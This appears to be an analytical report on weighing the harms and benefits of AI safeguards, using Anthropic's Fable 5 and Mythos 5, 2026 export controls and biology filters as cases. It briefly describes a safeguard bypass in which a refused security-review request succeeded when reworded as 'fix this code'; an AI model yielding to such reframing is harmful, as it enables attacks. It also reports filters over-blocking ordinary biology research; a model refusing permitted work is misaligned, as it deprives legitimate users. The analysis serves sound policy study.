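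The automated tests come closer to rerunning the task with an alternative, and some of the differences in score are small. On a virology test, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, compared with 0.50 for Claude Opus 4.7, which was already generally available, and 0.22 for human experts. On one of two long planning tasks, Mythos 5 scored slightly below Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes this to shorter answers and doesn't think Mythos 5 is really worse.

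Anthropic's own classifications also narrow the claim. In Opus 5's system card, Anthropic wrote that it treats the model as able to help people make known kinds of biological and chemical weapons. So if Fable 5 offers something unique, it is probably help with new kinds, or better help with known ones. For new kinds, Anthropic's threshold is the ability to stand in for scarce world-class experts, and the June system card places Mythos 5 close to but below it. A model below that threshold can still help experts more than any other model does.

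Anthropic's claim may therefore be true, but the published evidence supports "unusually helpful" better than "available nowhere else". There are good reasons to keep some of the evidence secret, and nobody should build a weapon to check whether the plans work. But a government laboratory could compare Fable 5 with its rivals on harmless tasks and publish only the scores.

Records of actual misuse don't settle the question either. Anthropic (2026) described operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some biological misuse. With one exception, they involved Claude models weaker than Fable 5. This could mean that weaker models were good enough for these users, that Fable 5's safeguards worked, or that Fable 5 had been available for less than three months.

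### The export controls of June 2026

The US government acted on a claim of marginal harm when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 to selected security partners with fewer safeguards. Two days later, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

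Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used code with known flaws and new code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused when they asked for a security review but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that test the repairs.

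Anthropic then reran the task on other models, as an auditor would. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, and its account omits the prompts and the number of attempts. Still, the result is plausible, since the task was much easier than searching an operating system. Moussouris also thought other leading models would find the same flaws.

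The rerun addresses the claim that Amazon had extracted something dangerous from Fable 5, but officials seem to have had a larger worry. CyberScoop reported that they feared people would bypass the safeguards and reach abilities that Anthropic had called dangerous. In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an administration official said that other models were not security threats because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos. To test that fear, an auditor would have to compare other models with everything the bypass could unlock, not only with the examples in Amazon's paper.

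Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that nobody had found one that opened up a wide range of harmful abilities. That answer is more relevant, but it concerns whether the safeguards would hold, which a rerun on Kimi K2.7 can't show. The company has since proposed scoring each bypass on four criteria, the first of which is how far it takes a user beyond existing tools. The others are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

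### Losing the best tools when others are nearly as good

On 14 June security experts led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, asked the government to lift the controls. In *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026), they wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that other models could reproduce Amazon's results. Axios reported nearly 150 signatories in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper, so the signatures were not independent checks of it.

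The two statements are in tension, because a good substitute reduces both the benefit lost through a restriction and the harm prevented by it. Suppose a model succeeds in 60 of every 100 tries, whether the user is repairing software or attacking it. If the best alternative succeeds in 10, withdrawing the model prevents 50 repairs and 50 attacks. If the alternative succeeds in 55, withdrawing the model prevents five of each. Someone who says that attackers will just switch to GPT-5.5 therefore has to explain why defenders can't do the same.

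Sometimes defenders can't use the alternative, or can use it only at a higher cost. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and finding each one costs $1,000 with the restricted model and $4,000 with the alternative. A defender with $20,000 could find all 20 with the restricted model but only five with the alternative. An attacker who needs only one flaw pays an extra $3,000. The alternative is then good enough for attackers, while defenders have lost a great deal, so both of the signatories' statements would be true.

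Cost is not the only difference that can have this effect, and some differences favour the restriction:

| Difference between the models | Defenders lose more if | Attackers lose more if |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | They must repair a flaw before a fixed date | Someone repairs the flaw before they can use it |
| Cost | They must search all of their code | They need many attempts and have little money |
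| Legality | Law or contracts bar them from using the alternative | The alternative's developer can spot them and close their accounts |
| Skill | They are a small team without security experts | They are novices who can't get a weaker model to work |

Legal access to Fable 5 probably mattered less in June than the rhetoric suggested. American defenders could still use GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few can have come to depend on it. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* uses 271 Firefox flaws to illustrate what defenders stood to lose, but Mozilla credited an earlier model, Mythos Preview, with finding them. Nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws defenders missed during the 18 days without Fable 5.

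The evidence that attackers lost nothing is equally weak. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris writes that the controls inconvenienced Chinese users without slowing them, because they carried on with GPT-5.5 and other models, but she gives no figures.

In *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, Stamos told Axios that other models could match the ability that had alarmed the White House, but only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn such results into fully autonomous attacks. This distinction makes the experts' position more coherent. It is a good argument for releasing Fable 5, provided that its safeguards hold. It is a weaker argument for Mythos 5, which the signatories also wanted back, because banning that model could have prevented real harm. The case for Mythos 5 depends instead on Anthropic having given it only to vetted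 partners.

The same analysis applies to the filter that Anthropic added to get Fable 5 back. The filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops a larger number of ordinary coding requests. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just reported could find the same flaws. For requests like those in Amazon's paper, the filter therefore prevents almost no harm and does little to defenders beyond delaying them. The loss is greater for difficult debugging that only Fable 5 could have done.

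### A catastrophe leaves no earlier case

Claims about rare disasters can't be tested in the same way. An auditor can review curl's bug reports or a hospital's scans, but no one has used an AI model to cause a pandemic, so there is no case to review. The absence of a case is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If a model created a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, there would still be about a 90% chance of ten years without one.

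A working safeguard also leaves little evidence that it prevented harm. A company can show people a flaw that its model found, but when its filter blocks a would-be poisoner, the company usually sees only a request much like one from a toxicology student. It can't easily tell whether the person would have hurt anyone.

This problem is limited to rare harms. Fraud, fake images and routine cyberattacks happen often enough to count, and investigators can trace which tools the culprits used and what other resources they had. For catastrophes, people have to rely on uplift studies, expert judgement and near misses, all of which involve guessing how a partial success would have turned out. In Anthropic's trials, chemists and biologists wrote plans that looked plausible, but every biology plan had critical gaps.

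### Who has to prove it

When the evidence can't settle a question, the decision often depends on who has the burden of proof. The experts' letter puts that burden on those who impose restrictions. Its signatories call it dangerous to take tools from defenders "without a good reason", and want any regulation to be based on scientific evaluations and go no further than necessary. Their best argument is that restrictions harm defenders immediately, while the benefits are speculative.

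Biologists had a similar dispute in 2014, over experiments that could make flu viruses more dangerous. The Cambridge Working Group wanted such work curtailed until someone had credibly assessed its risks and benefits. Scientists for Science replied that researchers could do it safely and that it was essential for understanding disease, which in effect left the burden of proof with those who wanted new limits. The US government paused funding for some of the experiments that October and lifted the pause three years later.

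For biological weapons, Anthropic puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the model. Anthropic called the protections it added to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. Its system card for Mythos 5 likewise treats the model as able to help with known weapons unless there is compelling evidence that it can't.

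But when the government restricted its models in June, Anthropic objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and called for a process "grounded in technical facts" (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Both positions suit Anthropic's interests, since Anthropic makes the decision in one case and the government makes it in the other. They can still be consistent, because a biological catastrophe could be far worse than a few exploited flaws, and withdrawing a whole model takes more away from its users than filtering one subject.

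Suppose a filter slows medical research enough to cause ten deaths a year, and the catastrophe it guards against would kill a million people. The filter is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of that catastrophe by more than one in 100,000. A trial with 153 participants, or even 153,000, could not measure so small a change. A reviewer who ignored the stakes and demanded strict proof of harm would therefore reject the filter even if it prevented many more deaths than it caused.

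People can abuse the same arithmetic, since almost any restriction might conceivably lower the chance of some disaster by one in 100,000. The best protection is to require that the figure be the reduction in risk, not the risk itself. If a malicious user could get the same help from an open-weight model, the filter achieves almost nothing, however terrible the weapon would be. It is reasonable to expect those who restrict a model to test the alternatives, though not to prove that a catastrophe would have happened.

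It also matters whether people can undo a mistake. The government reversed its export controls in under three weeks, and a developer can loosen a filter in a day, but patients who needed a drug sooner don't get that time back. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. That justifies asking for stronger evidence before releasing such a model than before imposing a temporary limit, as long as the limit has an end date and somebody uses the time to run the comparison.

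## The argument from a success to looser safeguards

People often cite a success with AI as a reason to loosen the safeguards on it. "AI did something wonderful, so stop restricting it" is easy to dismiss, but a careful advocate could set the argument out like this:

1. The outcome was good.
2. It needed the AI.
3. The safeguard blocked it, or would block the next one like it.
4. No narrower change would secure the benefit.
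5. The benefits of loosening the safeguard exceed the harms.
6. So the developer should loosen the safeguard.

The conclusion follows if all five premises are true, at least for anyone who judges safeguards by their consequences. An audit of a past success mainly tests whether the success needed the AI, so most of the argument remains unproved even if the claim passes. The biology filters on Claude Fable 5 are a good case for testing the other premises because Anthropic changed the filters within months of introducing them.

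### Fable 5's biology filters

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its filters caught almost all questions about biology. The filters are classifiers, small AI systems that look for risky requests and answers. When one flags something, a less capable model from the company's Opus series takes over. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) listed cybersecurity, chemistry and distillation (training another model on this one's answers) as the other subjects that could trigger a fallback.

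Researchers complained immediately. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, who parodied the model's replies: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." Some of the anger was over Anthropic's plan, soon dropped, to make some of the switches to a weaker model without telling the user. A scientist who doesn't know about the switch can't look for an alternative, and may wrongly conclude that the best model can't do the job.

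Anthropic said that Fable 5 handled 95% of cases in its tests without a fallback. That figure is compatible with blocking almost all biology requests, since most people were asking about other subjects. For a biologist, the share of requests handled without a fallback would have been close to zero.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked | Users in other fields |
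| 7 August | Rewrote the filter, cutting biology fallbacks by about 85% | Mostly patients, students and clinicians |
| September | Enrolled the first scientists in a verification programme | A small number of vetted researchers |
| By December | Invited life scientists to apply for Mythos 5.2 | Those who pass the vetting |

### The success, and what the filter blocked

Anthropic was advertising the model's abilities in biology while blocking most people from using them. According to pharmaphorum, the company said the model had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold and produced promising candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. These are good outcomes, though the candidates are still far from being usable drugs.

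Another of the launch projects is harder to classify. The model predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic called this promising for medicine, but warned that in the wrong hands it "could enable the design of dangerous viruses". An advocate of looser safeguards can reply that the same is true of much medical knowledge, and that this danger should be counted among the harms of loosening them.

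To decide whether a biologist needed Fable 5, an auditor should compare it with the Opus model that takes over when a filter catches a request, not with having no AI. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5 scored 24.7% on a test of scientific research by AI agents and Opus 5 scored 29.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. Fable 5.1, which came out in September, scored 52.6%. Both Fable models ran with their safeguards on, and Opus 5 did any biology tasks that the filters caught, so the scores don't show how well either Fable model would do at biology without filters. But if the gap between Fable and Opus grew in biology as it did overall, scientists lost much more capability when they were switched to Opus 5 in September than in August.

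An advocate could also make the weaker claim that the AI system sped the project up. This is easier to prove than indispensability, and it supports looser safeguards nearly as well because a year's delay to a project is a real loss.

The premise that the safeguard blocked the success cannot be true, because the success happened. The user either worked within the safeguard or took another route, as Hugging Face did when it switched to an open-weight model. The argument therefore always extrapolates from one success to different work that the safeguard would stop.

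Fable 5 is one of the better cases for arguing from a success to looser safeguards, because Anthropic also offers the same model with some safeguards lifted, as Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 can design a promising molecule, the filter is the main thing preventing a Fable 5 user from doing the same. Even after August, requests to Fable 5 about molecular design, virology and toxicology went to Opus 5.

### Narrower changes

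For everyday questions, the August revision disproves the premise about narrower changes. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier blocks, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and trained the classifier on new examples. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. A claim in July that patients could ask Fable 5 about a blood test only if Anthropic removed the classifier would have been wrong within weeks.

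But the critics were right that the filter was far too broad. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the over-blocking had become a running joke and that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task.

The 85% figure is easy to misread because fallbacks can drop a great deal while most of the lost value stays lost. In September Anthropic explained that the new filters fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, and that life sciences research and development would still go to its Opus models. Suppose the old filter caught 1,000 requests a day, of which 850 were everyday questions worth one point each and 150 were research requests worth 50 points each. Letting through all the everyday questions would cut fallbacks by 85% but recover only 850 of the 8,350 points, or about 10%.

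A better filter may not recover the rest. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. When a cure and a weapon share a step, a request for help with that step may look the same whichever one the user intends to make.

Cybersecurity seems easier to divide by task. Since September, Anthropic has let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws but not write exploits for them. It expects this and other refinements to reduce security filter interruptions in its coding tool by about 60% per session. Requests for exploits and simulated attacks still go to Opus.

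For biology research, the more promising narrower change is trusted access, which screens users instead of requests. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals access to Mythos 5.1. This model is identical to Fable 5.1 except that its safeguards allow professional research. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life scientists to apply for the newer model's advanced capabilities through the same programme.

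The programme's existence undermines the claim that loosening safeguards for everyone is the only way to help researchers, though it doesn't show that the programme is large enough. Advocates of loosening can best reply that vetting misses some legitimate researchers.

Vetting can also admit the wrong people. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. A programme that checked only credentials might have admitted some of them, because a university post or a list of publications doesn't show that someone's project is harmless. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked them, so monitoring can catch at least some misuse that vetting would miss. But Gounder, a physician, points out that no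 law required Anthropic to do this.

### What delay and exclusion cost

Anthropic defends the broad filter by arguing that holding Fable 5 back until the filter was more precise would have delayed everyone by weeks or months. Compared with a later release, the filter left biologists almost no worse off, since they would have been using an Opus model either way, and it left users in other fields better off.

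This is a reasonable defence of the filter, but it doesn't explain why scientists had to wait about three months for the first places in a trusted access programme. OpenAI had opened its own programme for vetted biodefence developers on 29 May, 11 days before Fable 5 came out, and Anthropic was already giving Mythos 5 to selected security partners. Setting up such a programme with a government takes time, and Anthropic may have had good reasons to be careful, but the way it chose to release the model still left scientists waiting.

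The delay was shorter for everyday questions. The export controls limited Fable 5's availability to about 40 of the 59 days before the August revision, and throughout that time people could ask another model the same questions. The main losses were probably interrupted work and somewhat worse answers.

Exclusion could do more harm than delay, because some people may never get access. In September, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to some US organisations, though it planned to add others in the US and abroad. A laboratory in Lagos working on a Lassa fever vaccine would have been excluded regardless of its credentials. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, but biologists and chemists who took one were still limited to Opus-class models.

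Katie Moussouris, the security executive who criticised the export controls, makes a similar complaint about defenders in her Luta Security post. She predicts that most of the organisations that need AI's help most will never qualify for Mythos. This seems plausible for small companies and laboratories, which have less time for applications and less to show a reviewer. But she wants to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders or greatly increase computing costs.

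Excluded researchers can still benefit from vetted researchers' work. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rewrote the code of seven open-source biology models so that they ran up to 2.5 times as fast with identical results. The company plans to publish the improvements, and any laboratory could then use them without access to Mythos. Laboratories benefit less when no vetted researcher is working on their problem, which may often be the case for diseases found mainly in poor countries.

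### An invented calculation

Suppose a safeguard blocks legitimate uses worth 100 points a year. People get 80% of that value another way, perhaps with an older model or a few more weeks of work, so only 20 points are lost. If the developer loosened the safeguard for everyone, the expected harm from misuse would be 20 points a year, but half of that would occur anyway because attackers have other tools. Loosening therefore adds 10 points of harm.

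| | No trusted access | Trusted access recovers three quarters of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the blocked uses | 100 | 100 |
| Achieved in another way | 80 | 80 |
| Recovered through trusted access | 0 | 15 |
| Still lost | 20 | 5 |
| Harm added by general loosening | 10 | 10 |
| Net effect of general loosening | +10 | −5 |

Without trusted access, the developer should loosen the safeguard. Once trusted access is working, loosening it for everyone else would add 5 in benefits and 10 in harm. The safeguard and the model are the same in both columns, so an auditor needs to know what access the blocked users already have to tell whether a success supports looser safeguards.

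An audit should subtract what people could do by other means from both the benefits and the harms of looser safeguards. An enthusiast who adjusts only the harms sets all 100 points of blocked uses against 10 points of added harm and gets a gain of 90. A sceptic who adjusts only the benefits sets 20 points of lost benefit against all 20 points of harm and gets a gain of zero. Adjusting both gives a gain of 10.

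On these numbers, general loosening and trusted access are equally good if trusted access recovers half of the lost 20 points, and loosening is worse if trusted access recovers more. The vetted users may also cause some harm. If they add 2 points of harm, trusted access has a net benefit of 13 and general loosening has a net benefit of 10, so moving from trusted access to general loosening loses 3 points instead of 5.

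A delay in opening trusted access can reverse the result. If it opens halfway through the year, it recovers only 7.5 points in that year. The remaining loss is 12.5, whereas general loosening would have gained 2.5. This may still not justify loosening the safeguard until the programme is ready. Someone who gets dangerous instructions in March can still use them in October, so most of the harm from a temporary loosening may come after it ends.

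The figures also depend on one another. Suppose a new open-weight model means that 90% of the harm would occur anyway, so loosening adds only 2 to the harm. If nothing else changes, general loosening gains 3 even with trusted access in place. But legitimate users can use the same model. If they can now achieve 95% of the value in another way, the safeguard reduces the value by only 5, trusted access recovers 3.75 of that, and general loosening loses 0.75.

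Nobody has published the equivalent of any of these figures for Fable 5's biology filters. The company knows how often the filters fire, but that rate doesn't measure the value of what they block. The company believes the expected harm is large because misuse could be catastrophic. The calculation can't establish whether it is right, but it does show which facts people on each side should be trying to find out.

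### The successes nobody sees

People who favour loosening have a powerful objection to all of this. Audits examine successes, but the worst harm a safeguard can do is prevent one. A scientist who gives up on a treatment because a filter keeps interrupting the work has nothing to announce, and the patients the treatment would have saved don't know that they lost anything. An auditor could find that no published success needed looser safeguards and still miss every success that the safeguards prevented.

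The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, made a sweeping version of this argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that people will die if AI is slowed at all, and called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder.

Andreessen's claim is plausible, because if AI will bring forward even one life-saving treatment, slowing all AI would probably lead to some deaths. But the claim leaves out the lives that slowing AI could save by preventing harm, and deaths that a safeguard prevented are as hard to observe as treatments that it delayed. The claim is also about slowing AI in general rather than filtering one subject. Anthropic says the broad biology filter let it release Fable 5 sooner.

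The objection is still correct that auditing successes can't measure these losses. Its supporters shouldn't have to name a patient who died, but they should have to give some estimate of how large the losses are, which they can do in several ways.

A developer could draw a random sample of blocked requests from its logs, with users' permission, and ask specialists which were legitimate. Interviewers would then ask the users who made those requests what they did next. Suppose 300 of 400 sampled requests were legitimate, and 240 of those users got what they needed elsewhere without much delay. The other 60, who were delayed longer or never got it, are 15% of the sample, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. If the filter blocked 100,000 requests that month, it caused roughly 11,500 to 18,500 such losses. The estimate would miss people who never asked because they expected a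 refusal, and it would count every loss equally, though a few valuable projects could matter more than all the rest.

If a trusted access programme has too few places for all the qualified scientists who apply, the developer could choose among them by lottery and, a year later, compare the projects of those who got places with the projects of those who didn't. This would be the best evidence of what vetted researchers lose without access, but it wouldn't measure the loss to people who could never pass the vetting.

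Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to 12 targets, and outside laboratories found that nearly 50% of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. To estimate how much the filter hinders this kind of work, someone would need to rerun it with the safeguards on, giving Opus 5 the same 12 targets, tools and budget.

Even a large difference in that rerun might matter less than it seems. If only 12% of designs work, and they succeed or fail independently, a laboratory that tests 20 of them still has a 92% chance of finding at least one that works. The loss would then mostly be extra laboratory work. But the quality of the designs also matters. On three targets, Mythos 5.1's designs bound ten times as tightly as the best entries in an earlier competition, although for one of the three, an entry that attached to a different part of the protein did about as well.

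Researchers can compare places or periods with different rules, as economists have tried to do with drug regulation. In 1973 Sam Peltzman estimated the effect of a 1962 US law that required companies to prove a drug was effective before selling it. The number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16, and he attributed most of the fall to the law. Later researchers found that drug development had also become less productive in Britain, though the decline was smaller, which suggests that the law was only part of the explanation. Researchers could compare American biologists who have Mythos with foreign ones who don't, if they can find laboratories that were making similar progress beforehand.

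Drug regulation also shows how such an estimate can mislead. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that the heart drug practolol could save 10,000 lives a year in the United States, where it was not on sale. Practolol also severely damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Trials of similar drugs later confirmed Wardell's view that this type of drug could save many lives. But anyone who had counted all 10,000 lives as lost because practolol was kept off the market would have left out the harm it did.

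None of these methods would detect the effect of a safeguard on the whole industry. Moussouris thinks every American developer is under pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards, to avoid being singled out for export controls. If she is right, comparing two American models would underestimate the loss, because both would block the same work.

### When the claim fails

If an audit finds that a celebrated success did not need the AI, that removes one argument for loosening the safeguard, but it is not evidence that the safeguard does any good. A developer who concludes that a filter must block little of value because the best example against it has been discredited is making the same mistake as someone who treats one real success as proof that the filter should be removed.

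Fable 5 used to block everyday biology questions, such as requests to explain a routine lab result. Almost nobody needed Fable 5 for these, because Opus 5, a nurse or a medical website could answer them, so a claim that it was indispensable would nearly always have been false. But its answers were also no more useful to a poisoner than those available elsewhere, so blocking them directly prevented almost no harm. Anthropic was right to let them through without waiting for evidence that a patient had needed Fable 5.

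The company's best reason for blocking them at first was that a filter needs a safety margin. People who want dangerous help disguise it as ordinary research, and a filter that blocks only obviously dangerous requests is easier to fool. This can justify blocking some harmless questions, but only if the margin stops people who would otherwise get through. A developer can test that by having outside experts try to bypass a wide filter and a narrow one, then comparing how much dangerous help they get with each. If they get no more with the narrow filter, the wide one isn't worth even a small inconvenience to legitimate users.
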